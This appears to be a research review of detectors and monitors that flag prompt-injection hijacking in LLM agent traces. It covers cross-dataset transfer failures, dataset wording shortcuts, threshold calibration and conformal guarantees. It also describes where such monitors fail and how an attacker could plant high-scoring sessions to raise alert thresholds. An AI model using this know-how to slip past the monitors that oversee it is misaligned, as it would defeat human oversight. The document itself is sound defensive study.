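Published results disagree about how often rankings carry over to new data. Rimal reports that a detector trained on employee records kept 97% of its detection power on agent traces. The detector in *TrajAD* lost less than one point of macro-F1 on a task area missing from its training data. But Sanna's detectors did no better than guessing when the agent's model changed, and Abbasi and colleagues found that every detector they trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo runs no better than chance.

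### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues trained their five detectors on 10,656 AgentDrift traces and tested them on the recorded AgentDojo runs. They also trained the same designs on AgentDojo runs and tested them on user tasks left out of training.

| Detector | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained within AgentDojo | Researchers' verdict on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.482 | 0.741 | Features too weak to judge |
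| Combined regression | 0.473 | 0.797 | Mixed |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 | Failed |
| Step-embedding detector | 0.481 | 0.956 | Failed |
| Word-based detector | 0.520 | 0.996 | Failed |

The 95% interval for every score in the second column includes 0.5. An alert from one of these detectors would not help an analyst judge whether a run was compromised. For example, the combined regression flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the compromised ones at its training threshold.

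New tools can't fully explain the failure. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage is only 7.5%. But when Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole AgentDrift domain, coverage was zero, and even the sequence model, the worst detector in that test, scored between 0.639 and 0.736. The mix of agent models doesn't explain the failure either. GPT-4o produced most of the compromised runs, but when the researchers reweighted those runs to match the models behind the harmless ones, the combined regression still scored only 0.486.

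The result depends on what counts as harmless. When the researchers also counted unsuccessful attacks as harmless, the AUROCs rose to between 0.572 and 0.645, because the detectors gave those attacks lower scores than ordinary harmless runs. This is little help to a company whose sessions are mostly ordinary, since the detectors still can't distinguish those from hijacked ones.

### Why the test within AgentDojo matters

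An AUROC near 0.5 on the new data may mean that the features carry no information about hijacking there, in which case training would not help. It may also mean that the information is there but the detector learned something else from the old data. Training the same design on the new data helps to distinguish these explanations.

Abbasi and colleagues divided the AgentDojo runs into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They kept all runs of a user task in the same part and repeated the procedure five times. To pass, a design needed an AUROC of at least 0.80, a 95% interval with a lower end of at least 0.70, and a minimum score on a measure related to precision. They counted a result as a failure of transfer only if the design passed this test but scored near chance after training on AgentDrift.

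The behaviour-only regression didn't pass, so its features are weak on AgentDojo wherever the training data come from. The combined regression missed the 0.80 mark by 0.003, but passed once the researchers removed 65 harmless runs in which the user openly asked for something that is an attacker's goal in other runs. These runs are probably hard to rank because the same actions can be harmless or malicious depending on who asked for them, and the regression doesn't use the request.

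The sequence model passed, but its result depends on how the researchers grouped the runs. In a second version of the test, they kept all runs with the same attacker's goal together, so the goals in the test data weren't in the training data. The three detectors that don't read text then scored only 0.645 to 0.719, so some of their success within AgentDojo came from having seen the same attackers' goals in training. There are only 30 of these goals. The word-based detector scored 0.987 in this second version, and the researchers didn't test the step-embedding detector this way.

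They finished writing these pass marks after seeing the transfer results, so a miss of 0.003 shouldn't count for much either way. The basic comparison is much more reliable, because all five designs gained at least 0.26 in AUROC from training within AgentDojo, and none of those gains is plausibly due to chance.

### How wording gives the answer away

The two detectors that read text had the most puzzling results. They scored 0.481 and 0.520 on AgentDojo, although they scored between 0.904 and 0.996 on AgentDrift domains that were missing from their training data. On their own, the AgentDrift scores look like good evidence that the detectors had learned something general.

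The likely reason is how Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated AgentDrift. They gave the language model separate instructions for each kind of trace, such as an attack that takes over the rest of the session or one that the agent refuses. Each set of instructions contained one worked example, and they used the same sets in all five domains. Attacked banking and medical sessions therefore share phrases. A quarter of the injected results contain "compliance review ext audit", and about one in eight contains "must be forwarded to". A detector trained on four domains can learn phrases like these and recognise them in the fifth.

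The model wrote the two classes from different instructions, and the word-based detector's AUROC of 0.999 on the standard test suggests that this was enough to make their style differ. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that style can't separate the classes, because the same model wrote both. The clues are spread through much of the text, not confined to a few obvious words. Abbasi and colleagues masked the invented people and companies, anonymised names and removed digits, and none of these changes moved the AUROC by more than 0.001. Masking amounts and attackers' addresses, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend, therefore probably won't remove the clues.

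AgentDojo's attacks can be recognised by five fixed phrases. A rule that flags any run containing one of them has an AUROC of 0.998, higher than that of any of the trained detectors. But the phrases also occur in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks. If unsuccessful attacks count as harmless, the rule's AUROC falls to about 0.56, because it mostly detects attempted attacks, whether or not the agent obeyed.

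The phrases a detector learns from AgentDrift are of little use in AgentDojo. The word-based detector flagged no AgentDojo runs at its training threshold.

This weakens the test within AgentDojo too. The word-based detector's score of 0.996 shows that a detector can learn to separate AgentDojo's two classes, but it may have done so without learning anything about hijacking. Its verdict of "failed" is the most certain of the five, but it may never have had a skill to transfer. AlignmentCheck is better evidence that the task is possible, because it ranked the same runs with an AUROC of 0.93 using only the user's request and the agent's actions.

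The finding also means that the published results for DriftNet, the design behind the step-embedding detector, may not carry over to new data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report an F1 of 0.983 for DriftNet on unseen AgentDrift tasks. Abbasi and colleagues' version reached 0.973 on the same tasks, so it is probably a faithful copy, but its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.481. The original might do better on AgentDojo, but nobody has published that test.

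### Test data that share too much with the training data

A detector can appear to generalise when the test data share some incidental feature with the training data, as with AgentDrift's templates.

For Zavrak's detector, which Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield, the shared feature was each task's set of tools. A random split inflated the detector's AUROC by 25.8 points, but by only 10.1 points for the version that read text. This smaller inflation is consistent with the failure of text-based detectors on AgentDojo, because Zavrak's new tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks and used the same attack methods.

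His data may contain another unintended clue to which sessions are attacks. The harmless sessions come from eight language models, but every attack targeted the same one, GLM-4-Flash. A detector that recognised this model's writing style would find the attacks more easily. Zavrak showed that tool names and result lengths don't reveal the model, but he couldn't rule out that the text does.

Combining several sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zavrak also built a mixed dataset from three collections:

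| Source | Harmless sessions | Attacked sessions | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 605 | 3,797 | 86% |
| ATBench | 502 | 497 | 50% |
| mcpbench | 832 | 0 | 0% |

With a random split, one of Zavrak's detectors scored 0.971 on the mixture, compared with 0.762 on ATBench alone. This isn't clear evidence that pooled training helps because, going by the counts in the table, a detector could reach about 0.81 just by recognising which collection a session came from and scoring it by that collection's share of attacks. Zavrak suspects his detector did some of this, and he doesn't claim that pooling helped.

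Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the same effect for classifiers that judge a single input to a language model, such as a user's prompt or an email the model reads. He collected about 105,000 examples from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, injected instructions and harmless text. His main classifier is a logistic regression on the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it reads.

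In the usual test, where the training and test data both include every dataset, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the usual test overstated the AUROC by 0.080 to 0.165.

After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six contained only malicious text and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could often label text correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier that he trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Relying on this shortcut can increase false positives on new data, as with Enron, a collection of business emails. The malicious-text classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of Enron emails when its training data included others from the collection and about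 17% when it didn't, although Fomin measured the two rates on different samples.

He doesn't attribute the whole gap to shortcuts of this kind. The accuracy gap was 12.5 points on datasets that each contain both malicious and harmless text, so recognising the dataset isn't enough to explain it. He identified 14 features that behaved like shortcuts, but disabling them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated.

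Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data didn't close the gap either, and the best gained only 0.7 points. One method removed the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one attack dataset but lowered it by 34 on another, with a small loss overall. This suggests that the signs of an attack partly overlap with the signs of its source, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

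Fomin's AUROC also depends on whether one threshold suits all his classifiers. AUROC can't be computed for a dataset that contains only one class, so he combined the scores from all the left-out datasets. Those scores come from different classifiers, each trained without a different dataset. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the combined AUROC can fall even if each would rank the texts in its own test set well. Some of the 8.0 to 16.5 points may therefore reflect shifted scores rather than worse ranking.

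Even after the drop, Fomin's classifiers scored between 0.829 and 0.920, far above Abbasi and colleagues' detectors on AgentDojo. This may be because Fomin trained on many datasets at once, while Abbasi and colleagues trained on only one. However, spotting malicious text is a different task from working out whether an agent obeyed it, and AgentDojo differs from AgentDrift in more ways than some of Fomin's datasets differ from each other.

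### Comparing the positive and negative results

The last column of the table gives each detector's score when its training data resembled the test data, followed by its score when the training data didn't.

| Study | What changed | Same generator? | Looks for | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues, held-out AgentDrift domains | Task area and tools | Yes | Attacks | AUROC, text-based detectors | 0.998–0.999 → 0.904–0.996 |
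| Abbasi and colleagues, AgentDrift to AgentDojo | Tools, tasks, trace origin, attacks and labels | No | Attacks | AUROC | 0.741–0.996 → 0.473–0.520 |
| Zavrak, tool names and sizes | Tasks | Same benchmark | Attacks | AUROC | 0.898 → 0.640 |
| Zavrak, text | Tasks | Same benchmark | Attacks | AUROC | 0.992 → 0.891 |
| Fomin | Dataset | No | Malicious text | AUROC | 0.996–0.999 → 0.829–0.920 |
| Sanna | Agent's model | No, but same tasks and backdoors | Attacks | Accuracy | 92.7% → 49.2% |
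| *TrajAD* | Task area | Same method of creating faults | Faults | Macro-F1 | 83.8% → 83.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Agent's model | No, but same tasks, tools and labelling model | Faults | F1 | 0.793 → 0.767 |
| Rimal | People replaced by agents | Probably not | Attacks | Retention | 97% |

The contradiction between the two tests by Abbasi and colleagues is the easiest to resolve. The clues in the wording were still there when they held out an AgentDrift domain, but not when they moved to AgentDojo. This explanation fits the evidence well, though they say they can't tell from their experiment which of the many differences between the collections caused the failure.

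The good result in *TrajAD* could have a similar cause. This is harder to argue for Liu and colleagues' detector because their sessions come from real runs of six models, so the writing style of a single generator can't explain why the detector worked on a model it hadn't trained on.

Both of these studies look for an agent's own faults, while most of the poor results are for detecting attacks, which may be harder to recognise in a new setting. But the studies of faults also kept more of the setting the same between training and test, so either difference could explain their better results.

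The studies also use different measures, so some of the disagreement is less direct than it looks. Sanna's accuracy of about 50% is weak evidence about ranking, because a shift in the scores could have caused it without changing the ranking. F1 also depends on the threshold, so the results from *TrajAD* and Liu and colleagues are stronger than a steady AUROC would have been, because their detectors needed a suitable threshold as well as good ranking.

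Two conflicts remain. Sanna and Liu et al. each changed the agent's model and got opposite results, but their detectors and training data differed too much for the comparison to show why. Rimal's 97% is hard to interpret without the scores behind it. If it reflects good detection for both people and agents, a detector transferred from people to agents more easily than others transferred between two collections of agent traces, which would need an explanation.

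### Changing one factor at a time

Abbasi and colleagues call for pairs of benchmarks that differ in only one respect. AgentDrift would be a reasonable starting point, because its weaknesses are so well documented. Researchers would train the detectors once on the existing data, then test them on new sets that each make one change:

| Factor | What the new test set would contain |
|---|---|
| Writer | The same tasks, tools and instructions, with another language model writing the traces |
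| Trace origin | The same tasks and attacks, carried out by a real agent with working tools |
| Attack wording | The same kinds of attack, with phrases drawn from a large and varied pool |
| Tools | The same tasks, with new tools that do the same jobs |
| Labels | The same traces, labelled by whether the attacker reached the goal |

The last change matters because the two collections define a bad session differently. Suppose a hijacked agent tries to send a file to the attacker but gets the address wrong. AgentDrift's rule would count the session as attacked because one of the agent's actions served the attacker, while AgentDojo's would count it as an unsuccessful attack. A detector trained under one rule would score lower under the other even if it correctly identified what happened in the session.

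Each new set would need its own equivalent of the within-AgentDojo test, because otherwise a low score could just mean that the new set is harder. With 400 harmless and 400 attacked sessions in a set, an AUROC of about 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.03, assuming the sessions are independent. That is precise enough to detect a fall to chance, but not to reliably detect small differences between detectors.

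Some factors may matter only in combination. For example, a detector might work with new tools if the wording is familiar, but fail when both change. Researchers could check for this by also starting with AgentDojo and making it more like AgentDrift one step at a time.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain withheld their generation instructions to avoid handing out a ready-made attack generator, so other researchers can't produce an exact copy of AgentDrift with a different writer. For the next release, Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to use several models, vary the attackers' addresses and add a small set of traces from live agents, labelled in the same way. If they make all of these changes in the same traces, they will have a better benchmark but still won't know which change affects detectors. They could find out with little extra work by releasing a separate test set for each change.

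The answer would also help a security team choose a remedy. If changing only the writer lowers the AUROC to chance, the detector has learned a writing style, and the training data should come from several models. If new tools cause most of the drop, hiding tool names during training is the easier first step. If the AUROC falls only when the labels change, the detector may be working properly, and the team first has to decide which sessions it wants to catch.

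## Do alert thresholds carry over, and how much local data do they need?

A detector that ranks sessions well in a new domain can still give analysts too many false alerts. If scores are generally higher in that domain, the false positive rate (FPR) at a fixed threshold rises.

Some thresholds seem to carry over. Liu and colleagues' fault detector flagged the same number of sessions from an unfamiliar model as were labelled faulty. But Abbasi and colleagues found that most of the thresholds they tested failed in new domains.

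### Most alerts are false even on familiar data

Precision is low whenever attacks are rare and the FPR isn't tiny, so part of the problem exists even without a change of domain. The table shows how Abbasi and colleagues' detectors did on AgentDrift's standard test at their training thresholds. The last two columns assume that 20 of every 1,000 sessions are attacked.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
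|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| Word-based detector | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 15 | 100% |

The combined regression has an AUROC of 0.879 but raises about 12 false alerts for each true one. The sequence model raises about 3 false alerts for each true one, although its AUROC is only 0.057 higher. If only 0.1% of sessions were attacked, the combined regression's precision would be 0.4%, or one real attack in every 250 alerts. The word-based detector has perfect precision because the wording in AgentDrift reveals the attacks.

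The sequence model's threshold is slightly off even here. The model catches 68.2% of new attacks instead of the intended 80%, probably because it fits the attacks it trained on more closely.

### What a new domain does to a fixed threshold

Abbasi and colleagues held out each of the five AgentDrift domains from training in turn. The combined regression's false positive rate was between 50.3% and 72.2% on the held-out domains, compared with 12.1% to 32.1% when the same domains were in the training data. At a 2% attack rate, at most 4% of its alerts on a held-out domain would be real attacks, even if it caught every attack.

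The sequence model was less predictable. In three domains its FPR rose from at most 7.1% to between 43.8% and 76.4%. These figures combine several copies of the model, trained from different random starting values. Each copy's threshold failed in every domain, but some copies raised too many alerts while others missed too many attacks. A security team with one copy couldn't have known in advance which problem to expect.

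Unknown tool names explain much of this, but the step-embedding detector's threshold also failed, even though that detector has no untrained input. The detector's FPR rose from 0.1% on the standard test to 4.6%, 4.9% and 10.6% in the held-out medical, coding and web domains. At a 2% attack rate, those increases reduce precision from over 90% to at most 31%, 29% and 16%. In banking and email, the detector missed attacks instead, with recall falling to 34.5% and 62.0%. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all five domains, so a different threshold would have helped in each.

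A detector with no training on either dataset can have the same problem. AlignmentCheck, the action monitor, ranked AgentDojo runs well when it used Llama 3.3 70B. Abbasi and colleagues compared two thresholds for it on those runs, one set to flag 80% of AgentDrift's attacks and the other 80% of AgentDojo's. Switching to the AgentDojo threshold reduced the FPR by 6.4 percentage points and recall by 7.5. The model's confidence in its answers differs between the two datasets, even though the monitor's question is the same.

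The behaviour-only regression's threshold did carry over in four of the five held-out domains, but this detector mostly measures text length, and the same language model generated the text for all five domains.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a threshold can still work with new tools. Its system checks each argument of a tool call and blocks values that seem to come from untrusted text. Each type of argument has its own threshold, because an outsider's email may legitimately shape the body of a message but shouldn't decide who receives a payment. The researchers set the thresholds on three of AgentDojo's four environments and tested them unchanged on the fourth, for six agent models. The target was to let through tampered recipients and accounts in no more than 2% of cases. The separate thresholds met it in all 24 tests, while a single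 threshold for all argument types, set by a similar method, met it in only 12.

But this is a limit on missed attacks, and the system met it by being strict, blocking or altering 30.6% of harmless values in the main comparison. The result shows that a strict system can keep missed attacks low in a new domain, but with many false positives.

### Matching the old alert rate

The easiest fix is to recalibrate with unlabelled sessions from the new domain. The team measures the share of sessions that raised an alert on familiar data, then adjusts the threshold until the same share of local sessions does. When Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions, the combined regression's average FPR fell by more than half, to between 21.7% and 31.2%. That is close to its FPR on familiar data, which was already too high to be useful.

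For the sequence model, the researchers calculated the effect at a 2% attack rate, an analysis they added after seeing related results. Recall fell to between 12.3% and 27.3%. On familiar data, the model raises 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions, about 14 of them real. If it still raises 58 in the new domain, the analysts' workload is back to normal, but only two to six of the alerts are real and most attacks go unnoticed.

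Matching the alert rate can't prevent this, because it sets only the total number of alerts. The detector's ranking of sessions determines how many of those alerts are real attacks. At this alert rate, a detector that ranked sessions no better than chance would catch only 5.8% of the attacks.

The old alert rate may also be the wrong target. If attacks rose from 2% to 10% of sessions, a detector limited to 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions would miss at least 42 of the 100 attacks, even if it ranked the sessions perfectly.

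### AcMAS and the weight of old data

AcMAS, the detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, can fail completely with a fixed threshold and then recover with local data. It monitors groups of cooperating agents by reading the activations of each agent's language model instead of a record of tool calls.

After an agent writes a response, AcMAS takes the activations in the model's last layer at the final token and scales them to a vector of length 1. It averages these vectors over known harmless responses to get a centroid that represents normal behaviour. The anomaly score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a new response's vector and the centroid, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. AcMAS flags scores above 0.12, a threshold chosen using labelled examples of harmless and compromised agents.

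That threshold hardly needs to change between datasets if each has its own centroid. Across five types of attack, the best value was always between 0.10 and 0.14.

The researchers then tested AcMAS with a centroid from the wrong domain. They built it from 100 harmless traces of agents answering common-sense questions (the CSQA dataset) and gradually added harmless traces from a new domain. The two new domains were InjecAgent, where attacks arrive through tool results, and PoisonRAG, where an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory. Their centroids were the furthest from CSQA's.

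| New traces added to 100 old ones | InjecAgent F1 | InjecAgent FPR | PoisonRAG F1 | PoisonRAG FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.49 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.56 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.83 | 19% |
| 150 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.90 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.86 | 16% | 0.92 | 7% |
| 250 | 0.89 | 10% | 0.93 | 6% |
| 300 | 0.92 | 7% | 0.93 | 6% |

At first AcMAS flagged every harmless case. Its F1 of 0.49 is misleadingly high, since a detector that flags everything gets that score if about a third of the cases are malicious. Performance recovered sharply with one new trace per old trace for PoisonRAG, and with two new traces per old trace for InjecAgent.

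An invented example shows why the recovery is so sudden. Suppose typical harmless responses in the old and new domains have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A new harmless response scores 0.50 against the old centroid. If new traces make up a third of the centroid, the score falls to 0.24. It falls to 0.13 at half and 0.06 at two-thirds. Most harmless responses therefore drop below 0.12 at about the same time.

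The old traces seem to have been a bigger problem than any shortage of new ones. When the researchers built and tested a centroid on a single dataset, 50 traces gave nearly the same F1 as 100. But when they mixed 100 InjecAgent traces with 100 from CSQA, the FPR stayed at 100%. Pooling domains can therefore harm a detector that represents all normal behaviour by one average. The researchers suggest giving new traces more weight, or discarding the old ones and computing a new centroid from 50 to 100 local traces.

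AcMAS can also update its centroid as it runs, using agents it has just classified as normal. This can't help when it flags every harmless agent, because it has no harmless examples to update with.

These results may not apply to detectors that read traces. AcMAS needs access to the model's internals, which companies that use a model through an API don't have. Each model also needs its own centroid. Moving a centroid requires only a new average, whereas a trained classifier may also need new labelled attacks. The AcMAS paper doesn't report AUROC after the change of domain, so it's unclear whether the ranking failed too or only the threshold.

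### Choosing the false positive rate in advance

Conformal calibration calculates an alert threshold to match the FPR a team chooses to accept, called α. It needs n harmless sessions from the new domain that weren't used to train the detector. The team scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Only sessions that score above the threshold raise an alert.

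With 199 sessions and α = 0.01, (199 + 1) × 0.99 = 198, so the threshold is the 198th score, the second highest. A new harmless session is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alert only if it takes one of the top two, a probability of 2 in 200, or 1%.

This argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores. It assumes only that the new harmless session is exchangeable with the calibration sessions, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

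It also shows why fewer than 99 sessions can't support a rate of 1%. With 99, the threshold is the highest score, and a new harmless session has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it. With 98, the threshold would have to be the 99th score, which doesn't exist. Using the highest score instead would give a rate of 1 in 99, slightly over 1%, so the only way to guarantee a rate of at most 1% is to raise no alerts.

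The lowest false positive rate that n sessions can support is 1/(n + 1). The shopping agent in Agent-Sentry's tests had 11 harmless sessions from its original tasks, which would support a rate of 8.3% at best. Rahman and colleagues met the same limit when they controlled missed attacks. Their calibration sets each had at most 22 examples of credentials, such as passwords, which was too few for their 1% target. They therefore combined credentials with other high-risk arguments.

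The 1% is an average over many possible calibration sets, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) makes clear. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. The table shows how often the true FPR would exceed twice the target, assuming independent sessions and no tied scores.

| Harmless calibration sessions | Threshold for α = 1% | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 2% |
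|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99th score | 14% |
| 199 | 198th score | 9% |
| 499 | 495th score | 3% |
| 999 | 990th score | under 1% |

Bates and colleagues also developed a stricter method that controls the rate for the particular calibration set a team has. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on email filters. The standard deviation of the FPR between samples was 0.6 percentage points with 100 calibration emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend that teams collect at least 1,000 harmless examples and have humans review everything until then.

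Many detectors score every step of a session, so longer sessions are more likely to trigger a false alert. The solution is to calibrate the alert threshold on the highest score in each session, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does for robots.

### What calibration costs in missed attacks

Conformal calibration controls the false-positive rate but doesn't improve how well the detector ranks sessions, so its guarantee can hold even when almost all alerts are false. Suppose that 2% of sessions are attacked and the threshold holds the false-positive rate at 1%. If the detector still catches 70% of the attacks, 59% of its alerts are real. If it ranks sessions no better than chance, it catches 1% of the attacks, and 2% of its alerts are real.

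Rahman and colleagues saw the reverse when they simulated attackers who no longer left their exact target value in the text. One of the scores then ranked tampered values worse than chance (AUROC 0.39). Recalibration still kept missed attacks below the limit, but the system had to interfere with 84% of the harmless values.

Scores with few distinct values cause a similar loss. Bista and colleagues asked language models to rate how likely an email was to be phishing. GPT-4o's ratings took only ten different values, so many emails had tied scores. At a target FPR of 1%, conformal calibration reduced its actual FPR from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. The method had no usable cut-off between these two results. Averaging three varied runs per email produced finer scores and achieved a recall of 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%.

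*PrefixGuard* (2026) found the same problem with agents. Its detector warns that an agent is about to fail its task, and the researchers calibrated it to a false alarm rate of 10%. In 25 of 48 runs it raised no alerts. Successful sessions had reached the highest risk level too often during calibration, so the method excluded that level as an alert trigger, and there was no higher level to use. In its best result, on the τ²-Bench benchmark, the detector caught 83.7% of failures with a false alarm rate of 8.8%.

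A monitor that answers only yes or no is the extreme case. AlignmentCheck with Llama flagged 17.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, so if a team calibrated its verdicts to a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor would probably never raise an alert. The team would have to use the model's probability of answering "true" instead.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee applies only while new harmless sessions resemble the calibration sessions. If a company adds a tool that appears in a tenth of its harmless sessions, and the detector scores all of those sessions above the threshold, the FPR rises from 1% to about 11%. Bista and colleagues give the general limit on the FPR as α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new harmless data, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. Nobody knows ε before the change, so the limit is of little use for planning.

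Measured changes can be much smaller than that. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a filter on one collection of harmless emails and tested it on another, the highest FPR they reported was 2.1%, against a target of 1%. Both collections were ordinary emails, though, and a new set of tools may change an agent's traces more. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robots, says that its guarantee holds only approximately when the robot meets tasks that weren't in the calibration data.

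*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that hidden attacks in the calibration set often push the false positive rate well below the target, because they tend to have high scores and so raise the threshold.

Undetected attacks in the calibration data can severely reduce recall. If 2% of sessions are attacked, a set of 199 unchecked sessions contains about four attacks. If a perfect detector scores all four above every harmless session, the alert threshold, which is the 198th-lowest score, belongs to the second-highest attack. A new attack then has only a 40% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the detector would miss 60% of attacks. An attacker could deliberately raise the threshold this way by planting a few high-scoring sessions.

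The FPR can rise above the target if the hidden attacks score lower than harmless sessions. It also rises if the team leaves out high-scoring harmless sessions, for example by calibrating only on sessions that an earlier detector cleared. Using a language model to review the sessions could introduce the same bias, since Llama 3.3 70B rejected nearly all of AgentDrift's hard negatives, the kind of session that is most important to include in a calibration set.

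People therefore have to do some of the checking, but they don't need to read every session. The threshold depends on the few highest scores, so a team with 199 sessions could review the top ten or so, remove any attacks and recalculate. At ten minutes per session, this would take under two hours, compared with about 33 hours for all 199. Low-scoring attacks would remain in the data, but they would barely change the threshold if there were only a few.

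The team would have to collect and check new sessions whenever the agent's tools, the agent's model or the detector changed. It would need at least 99 sessions from the new setup before it could guarantee a false positive rate of 1%. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test conformal calibration in their held-out domains. The step-embedding detector would be a good candidate for it, since it still ranked sessions well there and mainly needed a new threshold.
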